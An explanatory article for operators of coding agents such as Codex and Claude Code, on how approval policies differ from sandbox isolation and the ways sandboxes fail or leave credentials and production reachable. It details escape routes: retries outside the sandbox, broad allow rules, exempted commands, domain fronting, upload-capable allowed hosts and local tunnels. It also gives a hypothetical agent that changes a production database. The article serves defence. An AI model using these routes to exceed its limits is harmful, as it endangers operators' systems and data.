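# How operators confuse approval policies with sandbox isolation in coding agents

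## What is the difference between an approval policy and a sandbox?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that edits files, runs commands and calls tools to carry out a software task. The operator, the person or team that configures the agent, has two separate controls over it. An approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask before it acts. A sandbox limits what a running process can read, write or connect to, and the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces that limit whether or not anyone is watching.

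Approval policies and sandboxes are often used together. A sandbox makes it reasonable to ask the operator for approval less often, and vendors promote sandboxes partly for that reason. An operator who has turned off approval prompts may then assume that the work is isolated, even if no sandbox is running or the sandbox leaves production (the live systems and data that real users depend on) open to the agent. Distinguishing that mistake from a deliberate gamble requires knowing fairly precisely where each control applies.

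### From a request to a running process

The model inside a coding agent produces only text. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the model's actions and enforces the settings. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines it as everything in an agent except the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model in Codex either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of these calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of "fix the failing tests", which leads the agent to run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

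When the model requests an action, the harness checks the approval policy, then runs the call, refuses it, or asks the operator to approve it. If the harness runs a shell command, the operating system starts a process. On the operator's own computer, that process normally runs under the operator's user account, so it can open any file the operator can open. It can also use the operator's credentials, meaning any key, token, password or logged-in session that lets its holder act on another system. Anthropic tells its users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

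Agents also act through connectors, which are tool servers that give the agent access to outside services such as an issue tracker or a database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI tools to such services, and many hold their own credentials.

All of this makes up the agent's reach, meaning everything its actions can read, change or contact, including the remote systems its credentials give access to. An operator can look up the agent's settings in a minute, but working out its reach takes longer because reach depends on what is available in files, environment variables and open sessions.

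In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in downloaded code, and the agent may follow them as if the operator had given them. So even an operator who thinks the model is careful and well behaved has reason to care about what the agent can access or change.

### What it can touch, and when it must ask

*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of slides for a UT Austin course, explains the difference with two questions about the agent. The sandbox determines the answer to "What can it touch?", and the approval policy determines the answer to "When must it ask?" The slides add that permission rules in Claude Code can also block a tool call outright, so they have some bearing on both questions, though only at the level of tool calls.

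An approval check happens before a command runs and relies mostly on the command's text, whereas a sandbox restricts the process while it runs. Anthropic writes in its documentation that the operating system's limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

Commands often do more than their names suggest. `npm test` is the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests, but it runs whatever the project has defined under that name. Rules that match a command's text can therefore miss what the command does. An operator can block every command that begins with `rm -rf`, which deletes folders without confirmation, but a script can still perform the same deletion. UT Austin presents such rules as guardrails against accidents and relies on the sandbox to enforce the firm limit.

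An approval policy can be strict while the sandbox is permissive, or the reverse. Codex has a separate setting for each. One combination in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, meant for automated runs, is a read-only sandbox with approvals set to "never". The agent can read files but can't change them, and it never asks for approval. If the operator reverses both settings, the agent has full access to the machine but must ask before running any command outside a trusted set. The operator then has to answer many prompts, and every command they approve runs without a sandbox.

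Some products have only one of the controls. Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that OpenCode and Mistral Vibe have detailed permission rules but no operating-system sandbox. Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, runs its built-in tools with the user's permissions and has no sandbox of its own. Its makers defend the omission by saying that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

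Loosening the approval setting does not reduce what an agent can reach. The data company Snowflake has a coding agent with a mode called Bypass Approvals, which drops the prompts for file edits, terminal commands and database queries. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns: "The agent can still make destructive changes; you just won't be asked first." Experimental evidence also supports treating the controls separately. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested leading agents with each control switched on and off. Planted attacks succeeded far more often with automatic approval on, and almost never with the network cut off.

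Vendors present approval policies and sandboxes as a pair mostly because of approval fatigue, in which people who must click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. A sandbox lets the harness run routine commands without a prompt because its boundary limits the damage they can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the same rationale and notes that sandboxing and approvals "are different controls that work together". However, an agent can also run without prompts when it has no sandbox, so the absence of prompts is not evidence of isolation.

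### One migration script, four combinations

Suppose an operator tells an agent to fix a failing test. The test builds a temporary database from a schema file, which describes the database's tables and columns. This file is in the project folder and is out of date. The project has a migration script for this situation, which connects to a database, deletes one column, adds another, and rewrites the schema file to match. The script takes the database's address and password from the project's settings file, where somebody has left the details of the production database. The agent makes a sensible guess and runs the script, with no malice on anyone's part.

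| Settings | What the operator sees | What happens to the production database |
|---|---|---|
| Asks; sandbox without network access | A prompt for the script, then possibly a prompt to run it outside the sandbox | Nothing, unless the script gets permission to run outside the sandbox |
| Asks; no sandbox | One prompt for the script | The script changes it if the operator says yes |
| Never asks; sandbox without network access | No prompts, only a final message | Nothing, provided the harness doesn't let the script out on its own |
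| Never asks; no sandbox | No prompts, only a final message | The script changes it |

With prompts on and no sandbox, the operator's approval is the only safeguard. The prompt shows a command such as `python migrate.py` but not the address in the settings file, so the operator may not see that the command connects to production. An operator who knows the project well may catch this, but one who has approved forty harmless commands that morning may well miss it.

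With prompts on and a sandbox in place, the script starts and reads the password but fails to connect to the database. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that checks each destination. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so according to Anthropic they can't connect even to a host that the operator has allowed. The failure looks like an ordinary network fault, with an error such as "Network is unreachable" on Linux or "Operation not permitted" on a Mac.

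The agent may then request an escalation, which is a run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's Manual mode the operator gets a new prompt, titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". To somebody in a hurry this could easily pass for a second try after a network glitch, and a yes sends the migration to production after all. There may not even be a prompt. An allow rule is a stored rule that lets matching actions run without one, and in Claude Code an allow rule that matches the script also approves the retry outside the sandbox. (Codex, in its default setting, skips the prompt for the script itself, because a command that stays inside the sandbox needs no approval. It asks only about the escalation.)

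When prompts are off and the sandbox is on, the result depends on whether the harness refuses or approves the escalations it would otherwise have asked about. The "never" setting in Codex refuses them. Zhu and colleagues describe it as no prompts and no escalation, with the agent doing what it can inside the limits. Claude Code has a mode of each kind. Its "dontAsk" mode denies the retry, while "bypassPermissions" runs it without a prompt unless the operator has added a rule or setting against that. In bypassPermissions mode, the agent can therefore still drop a column from the production database with the sandbox on. If the harness refuses the retry, the agent can fix the test by editing the schema file directly.

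With prompts off and no sandbox, the script deletes the column in production and updates the schema file, and the test passes. The operator then reads a final message that accurately reports all this. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these checkpoints can't cover actions on databases and other remote systems, so recovery depends on whatever backups exist.

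The agent can read the password under all four combinations because the file is in the project folder, where the agent works, and the sandbox in this example blocks the connection but not file reads. Many operators might not expect that Claude Code's default sandbox lets commands read nearly the entire computer, including credential files.

### The mistake, defined

Not every permissive setting is a misunderstanding. The mistake that concerns operators here requires three conditions to hold at the same time:

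1. The approval setting is permissive, so the agent can take consequential actions without a prompt.
2. The operator counts on isolation to make that safe.
3. Credentials or production systems are within the agent's reach all the same.

An operator who approves every command without relying on a nonexistent sandbox is knowingly taking a risk, though one can disagree with that choice. The instructor of the Texas course, for example, shows students a personal settings file that approves every shell command. The instructor explains that everything important is committed and pushed to another machine, a list of rules blocks the classic disasters, and the instructor reviews the agent's changes. The instructor also tells students not to start with this setup.

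An operator who believes that an agent is contained is right if the agent can't reach anything outside its sandbox. An agent that runs without approval prompts in a container with no credentials and no route to production can damage the container and little else. If the harness still asks for approval before every consequential action, an operator who approves the prompts without reading them is being inattentive, and a correct understanding of sandboxes wouldn't fix that.

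Whether the operator relied on isolation is the hard condition to establish from outside, because that reliance is a belief and no settings file records it. A permissive mode alongside a production password is an exposure, but it takes other evidence to show whether the operator misunderstood the setup or knowingly accepted the risk.

The mistake comes in two forms. In the simpler one, the operator believes a sandbox is running when none is. The operator may have chosen a permission mode (a named setting that selects an approval policy) and assumed that it included isolation. Or the tool's sandbox may be off by default, as Claude Code's is, or may have failed to start because a software package was missing. The never-ask run without a sandbox in the migration example fits this form if the operator thought a sandbox was running.

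In the other form, a sandbox works as designed but doesn't cover what matters. Claude Code's sandbox wraps shell commands, while the agent's file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide from its IT service, describes assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads as the "most common mistake", but gives no figures. Codex has a similar gap. Bolin notes that its sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A container around the whole agent closes some of these gaps, but the agent can still reach whatever the operator puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if the agent runs with full access, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

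The migration example shows this form if the agent also has a database connector that holds the production password and runs outside the sandbox. The script's own connection still fails, but the agent makes the same database change through the connector. Switching on a sandbox would have helped the operator who had none, but it doesn't help this operator, whose sandbox was already on.

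## How do coding tools set the two controls, and when is the sandbox missing?

OpenAI's Codex provides a sandbox by default, but Anthropic's Claude Code does not. Since autumn 2026, Claude Code's defaults also produce few approval prompts on any plan, because a second model now reviews actions in the operator's place. The two tools look much alike in a terminal, so an operator who switches from one to the other could easily assume the defaults are the same. Defaults also change within months, so advice from spring 2026 may already be out of date.

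### Codex has a key for each control

Codex takes its settings from a configuration file, `config.toml`, or from flags on the command line. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the `sandbox_mode` key three values:

- `read-only` lets the agent read files but not change them.
- `workspace-write` also lets commands write in the workspace, which is the current folder plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. The network stays off unless the operator turns it on.
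- `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox.

The `approval_policy` key decides when Codex asks:

- `untrusted` runs only known-safe read operations without asking.
- `on-request` runs whatever fits inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it.
- `never` turns the prompts off.
- `granular` keeps some kinds of prompt, such as those for leaving the sandbox, and rejects the other kinds of request automatically.

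OpenAI documents these combinations:

| Purpose | Sandbox | Approvals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto preset | `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Works freely in the workspace; asks before writing elsewhere or using the network |
| Read-only browsing | `read-only` | `on-request` | Answers questions; asks before edits, commands or network use |
| Automated runs | `read-only` | `never` | Reads files and never asks |
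| Free editing, checked commands | `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | Edits files; asks before untrusted commands |
| Auto-review | `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Same sandbox as Auto, but a reviewer agent answers eligible requests |
| Dangerous full access | None | None | Runs everything with no prompts |

Codex recommends the Auto preset for folders under version control, such as Git, and `read-only` for other folders. Even in a writable workspace, Codex keeps its settings folder and Git's data folder read-only, so a command can't loosen the settings for the next run.

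Setting approvals to `never` doesn't change the sandbox, whereas the flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` removes both controls. OpenAI also gave this flag the alias `--yolo`, which doesn't mention the sandbox. An operator who copies a command containing `--yolo` might think it only stops the prompts, when it also opens the whole machine to the agent. The flag also switches web search from OpenAI's stored index to live pages, which exposes the agent to more prompt injection.

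Other names can mislead by sounding less restrictive than the settings they refer to. OpenAI's example of a saved preset, `full_auto`, combines `workspace-write` with `on-request`, so the sandbox stays on and Codex still asks for approval before leaving it.

Codex can restrict commands' network access to a list of domains, but only through the `network_proxy` feature, which is off by default. If the operator turns on network access without that feature, commands can connect anywhere.

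### A forgotten key can cancel a Codex profile

OpenAI is replacing the single sandbox key with permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026. A profile is a named set of rules for files and network destinations. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, and operators can write their own. The `default_permissions` key selects which profile to use.

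Profiles allow finer limits than `sandbox_mode` does. For example, an operator can make a project writable but deny access to every `.env` file, where many projects keep passwords. If a profile's file rules are missing or empty, Codex keeps access restricted and prints a warning at startup.

However, profiles don't combine with the older settings. Codex ignores `default_permissions` if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file it loads, if the operator passes `--sandbox`, or if the selected configuration preset sets the old key. (There is one exception: an administrator's list of allowed profiles makes Codex use profiles regardless.)

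An operator might write the profile that protects `.env` files but forget an old `sandbox_mode` line in another file. If that line reads `workspace-write`, a sandbox runs without the `.env` rule. If it reads `danger-full-access`, no sandbox runs. In either case, an operator who checks the file containing the profile will still find the rules they expected.

The fix is to search every loaded configuration file for the old keys and delete them. The `codex sandbox` command runs a test command under the sandbox, with an option to name a profile. This shows what a profile blocks, but it doesn't prove that a normal session uses the profile. OpenAI's telemetry, which is off by default, is better evidence of that because it records the sandbox and approval policy at the start of each conversation.

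### Claude Code's modes leave the sandbox switch alone

Claude Code has six permission modes and a separate sandbox for shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026) describes what each mode runs without a prompt. If the sandbox is on, the mode also affects how Claude Code handles escalations.

| Mode | Runs without a prompt | Retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Reads | Operator gets a prompt |
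| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Operator gets a prompt |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands a second model approves where that review is available | Depends on the session |
| `auto` | Everything, subject to the second model's review | Second model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Reads and whatever the operator approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Runs at once |

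Allow and ask rules can change the result in the last column. No choice in the first column turns the sandbox on. The operator turns it on by typing `/sandbox` in a session or by setting `sandbox.enabled` to true in a settings file. Anthropic states that "`/sandbox` is not a permission mode."

Claude Code's starting mode for interactive sessions has become more permissive. In September, the default was `auto` on some plans and Manual on others. By late November, Anthropic had made `auto` the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283. Scripted runs have started in the stricter Manual mode since version 2.1.302, and Claude Code denies any call in them that needs approval if nobody has arranged for it.

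So a new user of Claude Code now starts with few prompts and no sandbox. Anthropic chose this combination knowingly. Its table of common setups lists the isolation needed for `auto` mode as "None" and describes a sandbox or container as an additional defence. An operator who knows this has accepted a design whose merits depend on the second model. The problem is an operator who sees the agent working without interruption and wrongly concludes that it is in a sandbox.

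Anthropic says that `bypassPermissions`, also available as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, requires isolation in a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime. Claude Code does little to check for this isolation. Interactive sessions show a warning only until the operator accepts it once. On Linux and macOS, the tool also refuses to start in this mode as root unless it detects a sandbox. An operator who accepts the warning can therefore use this mode from a normal user account on a laptop with no isolation.

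Choosing `bypassPermissions` weakens an active sandbox but doesn't turn it off. Claude Code then runs retries without a prompt and lets sandboxed commands connect to hosts outside the operator's list of allowed domains. The `strictAllowlist` setting or an administrator's lock on the list blocks those connections. Without either, the sandbox still limits where a command can write on its first attempt, but the operator loses most of the sandbox's other restrictions.

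### Fewer prompts with the sandbox on, in any mode

Claude Code's sandbox has its own approval setting, auto-allow, which lets Claude Code run sandboxed commands without asking. Auto-allow is the default once an operator enables the sandbox in a settings file. The alternative, regular permissions, keeps the usual prompts and applies the same file and network limits.

Auto-allow works almost independently of the permission mode, except in plan mode and for certain commands that the second model reviews in `auto` mode. Even in Manual mode, the agent can change files through shell commands without a prompt, although Claude Code would ask before making the same change with its file-editing tool. Claude Code still prompts in some cases, such as when a rule requires it for a named command like `git push`, or when a command would delete critical folders.

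Claude Code may show no prompts because a sandbox is containing the commands, a second model is reviewing them, or the operator has turned the checks off. The names of the settings are easy to confuse. In Claude Code, "auto mode" means a model reviews the commands, and "auto-allow" means they are approved because they run in the sandbox. In Codex, the "Auto" preset means the agent can write within the workspace but asks before acting outside it.

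### Five of eleven harnesses have no sandbox

Codex and Claude Code are unusual in having a built-in sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven harnesses and found sandboxes built on operating-system features only in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. They examined July 2026 releases, but used a circulated snapshot in place of Claude Code's source. OpenHands can run its work in containers or remote workspaces, and Mini-SWE-Agent and Hermes let the operator plug in a container or similar environment. Aider, OpenClaw, Mistral Vibe, Pi and OpenCode have no sandbox of their own.

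| Tool | Built-in sandbox | On by default? | Most permissive mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Yes | `--yolo` drops it |
| Claude Code | Yes, for shell commands | No | `bypassPermissions` keeps it on but lets commands leave |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Unclear | `YOLO` approves every action; effect on the sandbox unclear |
| Hermes | Only through a container or remote backend | Depends on the backend | `--yolo` keeps a short list of forbidden commands |
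| Mistral Vibe | No | No | `auto-approve` has no sandbox to drop |
| OpenCode | No | No | No sandbox to drop |
| OpenClaw | No | No | No sandbox to drop |

Gemini CLI has a sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows, and it removes likely passwords and tokens from a command's environment before running it. Its sandbox policies cover the plan, default and accepting edits modes. It is unclear what protection applies in `YOLO` mode, where it would matter most. The study does not show what Cursor or GitHub Copilot in VS Code does by default, because neither is among the eleven tools it covers.

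By default, OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder. It asks for approval mainly when it tries to read `.env` files, reaches outside the project or gets stuck in a loop. It examines shell commands carefully. For example, if an operator chooses "always allow" for a commit, OpenCode stores permission for `git commit` commands, not for every use of Git.

OpenCode's source code also uses the word "sandbox" for a Git worktree, which is a second working copy of a repository in a separate folder. A worktree keeps two sets of edits from colliding, but it doesn't stop a process from reading the operator's credentials or connecting to a database. Mistral Vibe has an optional worktree too. People might naturally call it "isolated", which could also lead an operator to think it limits what a process can access.

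An operator can't infer from a coding tool's size or polish that it has a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither has an operating-system sandbox. In an earlier edition of their study, Barbaste and colleagues raised the possibility that the largest projects have sandboxes and small ones don't, since the two largest tools were then also the two with sandboxes on every major platform. That pattern did not hold in the later, larger sample.

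Hermes relies mainly on rules about commands. It blocks twelve command patterns, including one for wiping the whole disk, even under `--yolo`. It also fixes the `--yolo` setting at startup so that hidden instructions can't turn it on mid-session. These rules prevent some disasters, but like any check on a command's text, they don't limit what a permitted script does once it runs.

### Permissive modes often drop the sandbox too

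In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested ten harnesses by hand and found that none of those with a most permissive mode kept the sandbox in that mode. If that holds generally, an operator who selects such a mode to avoid approval prompts usually also gives up isolation.

The evidence for this is weak. Joshi doesn't name the products, kept no record of versions or dates, and says the comparison is from memory. The Codex `--yolo` flag fits the pattern. Claude Code fits it only loosely, because its sandbox has a separate switch and `bypassPermissions` weakens the sandbox without turning it off. The finding is a good reason to check what a permissive mode does in a particular tool, but it can't reliably show how many tools fit the pattern.

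In Joshi's account, dropping the sandbox is simple for the developer, but then "one click turns any injected instruction into the person's full power". The alternative is to skip the prompts but keep the sandbox and a set of firm refusals. Programs that start their own sandbox can then fail, because one sandbox often can't run inside another, and they need an approved retry outside. That is a real nuisance in a mode meant to avoid interruptions, and it may be part of the reason developers drop the sandbox instead.

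### The sandbox that never started

Most of the documented ways to lose a sandbox without noticing are in Claude Code, partly because Anthropic documents its exceptions thoroughly. Other tools don't necessarily have fewer.

In the simplest case, the sandbox is missing because the operator never turned it on, or turned it on only in another project. When an operator picks a mode in the `/sandbox` panel, Claude Code saves the choice in the current project's local settings, so the next project the operator opens has no sandbox unless its own settings enable one. Setting `sandbox.enabled` to true in the user settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, turns the sandbox on for all of the operator's projects.

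An enabled sandbox can also fail to start. On Linux it depends on two packages, bubblewrap and socat. If either is missing, or if the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, which security engineers call failing open. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described a warning when this happens. The October version describes the same fallback but doesn't mention a warning, so operators may not see one.

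Windows is the most common unsupported platform. Claude Code has no sandbox when it runs directly on Windows, and in June 2026 Anthropic directed those users to a container, a virtual machine or WSL2 (a Linux environment inside Windows). Codex has a native Windows sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI also builds bubblewrap into Codex instead of relying on the operator to install it, which avoids one cause of failure on Linux.

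A failed sandbox start may be easiest to miss in the permissive modes. In Manual mode, an operator relying on auto-allow should notice the prompts coming back, because auto-allow approves only commands that run inside the sandbox. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the prompts were already off, so none return to alert the operator.

If `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` is set to true, Claude Code exits at startup when the sandbox can't run. The `/sandbox` panel lists missing packages.

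A quick test is more reliable than reading the settings. The operator switches to Manual mode and asks the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create an empty file in the home folder. A working sandbox blocks it, unless the operator has made the home folder writable. Two details can spoil the test:

- The operator has to ask the agent to run the command. A command typed at Claude Code's own `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox.
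- The operator has to decline if the agent offers to retry outside. In `bypassPermissions` mode the retry would happen without an offer, and the file could appear even with the sandbox on.

### Commands with permission to leave

A command can run outside the sandbox even when the sandbox is on. Some programs don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and the operator can exempt them by listing them under `excludedCommands`. The sandbox then doesn't restrict a matching command's access to files or the network.

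Docker and many database clients need an exemption from the sandbox. On a Mac, `gh`, which controls GitHub, `gcloud`, which controls Google's cloud, and `terraform`, which builds and destroys infrastructure, may also fail to make secure connections from inside it. Anthropic suggests excluding these three tools, and notes that they then run with full access and their stored credentials. So the commands most likely to need an exemption include several that can change production. An operator might add exemptions one at a time to fix broken commands and still think of the work as sandboxed.

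In May, Anthropic suggested exempting `docker *` from the sandbox, which covers every Docker command. By October it was recommending narrower patterns such as `docker compose *`. The narrower pattern still leaves a gap, because the agent can edit the project file that configures `docker compose` and then run the command outside the sandbox.

Claude Code also accepts `excludedCommands` entries from a repository's own settings files, unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. An operator who downloads a project can therefore inherit sandbox exemptions that someone else wrote.

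It isn't always obvious which commands an entry covers. If an operator excludes `docker compose`, the command runs outside the sandbox when the agent runs it alone, but inside when the agent chains it to a command that isn't excluded. To check, the operator can switch to Manual mode and ask the agent to run a matching command that changes something. The prompt's title ends in "(unsandboxed)" if the command is leaving the sandbox. An ask rule for the same command forces a prompt on every run, even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

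### An old "yes" can cover a new command

Allow rules are a less visible way for commands to run outside the sandbox. In the migration example, Claude Code needed only a matching rule to retry the script outside the sandbox without a prompt. The operator may have written such a rule for a different reason.

The program `make` runs whatever tasks a project defines. With auto-allow on, Claude Code can still prompt for a sandboxed command such as `make CC=clang`, which chooses a compiler. Anthropic suggests the rule `Bash(make *)` to avoid this prompt. But if the project also defines `make deploy`, which publishes the software to production, the rule matches that command too. When the agent runs `make deploy` in Manual mode, the sandbox blocks the connection and the command fails. The agent then retries it outside the sandbox, and the rule that the operator added to silence a compiler prompt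 approves the deployment.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, labeled "Strict sandbox mode" in the panel, stops the agent from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Commands listed under `excludedCommands` still run outside it. An operator who wants to permit some retries can instead add an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`. Claude Code then prompts for approval before retrying each shell command outside the sandbox, even in `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes. The ask rule takes priority over a matching allow rule.

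Strict mode had a gap before version 2.1.285. If an operator turned off retries in their user settings, a project's settings could turn them back on. An operator on an older version may therefore lack the protection even with the correct user setting.

Joshi describes a stricter design for these stored permissions in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. There, a standing permission to leave the sandbox applies only to the identical command, character for character, so approving `make CC=clang` would not cover `make deploy`. Users see more prompts as a result, since even a small change to a harmless command requires new approval.

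### Settings that outlive their container

Operators sometimes remove the sandbox on purpose because they intend a container to replace it, which can be sound practice. A container may block the system features that the Codex sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI tells operators to set up the container as the boundary and run Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`.

The risk is that the setting stays in effect outside the container. An operator might save `sandbox_mode = "danger-full-access"` in a configuration file and later run Codex directly on a laptop that loads the same file. Codex then runs without a sandbox, and the saved line also overrides any permission profile the operator has written since. Claude Code's approval settings carry a similar risk. If the user settings make `bypassPermissions` the default mode, it applies to every terminal session on that machine unless a flag or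 another settings file overrides it. Claude Code ignores the same line in a project's settings files, so a downloaded repository can't switch the mode on.

These options are safest in the command that starts the agent inside the container, because that command does nothing elsewhere. Operators don't always need them. OpenAI's example container includes bubblewrap, so Codex can keep its own sandbox there if the container grants the necessary permissions. Claude Code also has a setting for containers, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, but Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens the sandbox and should be used only where something else provides the isolation.

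A container can isolate less than the operator thinks, most simply when it has direct access to a folder on the host machine. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands when it runs commands in a container, but restores the checks if the container has a host folder attached.

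## What can an agent still reach from inside a sandbox?

When the sandbox works as intended, a coding agent's shell commands usually can't change files outside the project or connect to unapproved hosts. They can still read most of the disk, including the folders where developers keep keys and passwords. The agent also has tools that run outside the sandbox, and some of these hold their own credentials. The danger to production depends mostly on which credentials are on the machine and whether the agent can connect to the systems they give access to.

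### Narrow writes, wide reads

By default, commands in both Codex and Claude Code can read files almost anywhere but write in only a few places. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block. Until the operator adds a rule against it, commands can therefore read stored cloud passwords and the SSH keys that log the operator in to other machines.

The Codex default is easier to misread because it lets commands read files outside the workspace, while OpenAI's guide to approvals and security says the sandbox "limits what it can touch (typically to the current workspace)". An operator could reasonably think that limit covers reading. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, a May 2026 account from OpenAI's engineering team, states that by default Codex can read files "almost anywhere". In a note on a code change,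 OpenAI's developers likewise describe `read-only` and `workspace-write` as "full-read" modes. To stop commands from reading the rest of the disk, the operator has to write a custom permission profile.

Native Windows is a partial exception. The stronger of the two Codex sandboxes there runs commands under separate Windows accounts, which can't read the operator's home folder until Codex grants them access. OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, a code change from February 2026, excluded ten folders from that grant, including those that usually hold SSH keys and AWS, Azure and Kubernetes logins. The stated reason was compatibility, because SSH software reports a problem if other accounts can read its keys. The extra protection seems to be a side effect, and operators on Mac or Linux don't get it.

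Even when commands have no network access, whatever the agent reads becomes part of its conversation with the model, and the harness sends that conversation to the model's provider. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that isolation doesn't change this. If the agent reads a production password, the password leaves the laptop, though that doesn't mean an attacker has it. The agent could also copy the password into a project file, which the operator might later commit and publish without noticing.

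An agent's edits to project files can also have effects outside the sandbox later, when the files are used outside it. Suppose the agent edits a deployment script, and the next day the operator runs it from an ordinary terminal with a working cloud login. The agent's changes can then affect production. For this reason, OpenAI advises operators to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive. Claude Code blocks writes to some files inside the project, such as its own settings, shell startup files and Git hooks, because a command that edited them could cause code to run outside the sandbox. It can't block writes to the project's ordinary scripts, because editing them is the agent's job.

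### What an allowed-domain list lets through

Most projects eventually need network access because builds download packages, so operators tend to allow a few hosts. In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and in Manual mode a command that needs a new host triggers a prompt. If the operator picks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer as a rule for its web-fetching tool, and that rule also lets sandboxed commands reach the host in later sessions.

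The proxy that enforces the list checks the requested host's name against it. Most traffic is encrypted, and by default the proxy doesn't decrypt it, so it can detect a connection to `github.com` but can't distinguish a library download from an upload of private code or the deletion of a branch. Anthropic also warns about domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed host but its traffic goes to a different one.

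Even a genuine connection to an allowed host can send data to an outsider. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* gives two ordinary examples. A team that wants its agent to reach one storage folder may allow every address under a large cloud provider's domain, but any customer of that provider can rent an address there, including an attacker. A team that allows Google's document site also allows Google Forms, where a prepared link can submit data as soon as a program opens it. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in such warnings, but these examples don't depend on any figures, and anyone can follow how they work.

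An agent can leak code without being malicious. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison described a bug report that asks the agent to run a short script and describe the result. The script sends the project's latest commit to an outside address, and an agent trying to be helpful would run it. An empty list of allowed domains would block the upload, but a list with one host that accepts uploads from anyone might not.

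A permitted host can accept a destructive request for much the same reason. Cloud providers and source-hosting services usually accept list and delete requests at the same address, so a rule that allows the address allows both. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a finer control in Codex's cloud product. The operator can allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to fetch information, and so block methods such as POST and DELETE. This should stop most destructive calls to a service that follows these conventions. It wouldn't stop the Google Forms link, which works with a GET request.

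Local services are another way out of the sandbox. Some developers reach a production database through a tunnel, a program that listens on their laptop and forwards everything to the real server. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect to the tunnel directly, because the sandbox gives it a private version of the laptop's local network. On a Mac, an operator may turn on `allowLocalBinding` so that the agent can test a web server. Sandboxed commands can then connect to any port on the laptop, including the tunnel's, though the setting's name doesn't suggest that it could give them access to a database.

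### Tools that follow other rules

According to the University of Vermont, commands and Claude Code's file tools can reach the same files under different rules, because the file tools run outside the sandbox. If an operator adds a password file to the sandbox's `denyRead` list, a command can't open the file but the built-in Read tool still can. Similarly, the allowed-domain list limits commands but not the built-in web-fetching tool.

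Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points such as after every edit, also run outside the sandbox, with the operator's full access. Operators usually write hooks themselves and have little reason to distrust them, but a hook that runs the project's tests after each edit runs code that the agent has just written. Claude Code's language servers, plugin monitors and small helper commands, such as the one that fills the status line, have full access as well.

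With computer use, the agent opens applications and controls the screen. Anthropic notes that this happens on the operator's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application. An operator who approves the browser therefore also approves access to any website it is logged in to, which on a developer's laptop may well include the cloud provider's control panel. Subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task, are less risky because their shell commands run under the same sandbox settings.

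Connectors are the most important thing outside the sandbox because they are designed to act on outside systems. A local connector in Claude Code also has full access to the machine. OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for a connector call that the connector's developer has labeled destructive. That check won't catch a deletion the developer forgot to label.

Some connectors don't use the operator's network. For agents that developers build on its platform, OpenAI distinguishes between connectors that connect from the developer's environment and remote connectors, which connect from OpenAI's service. A firewall on the developer's machine doesn't affect traffic between OpenAI and a remote connector.

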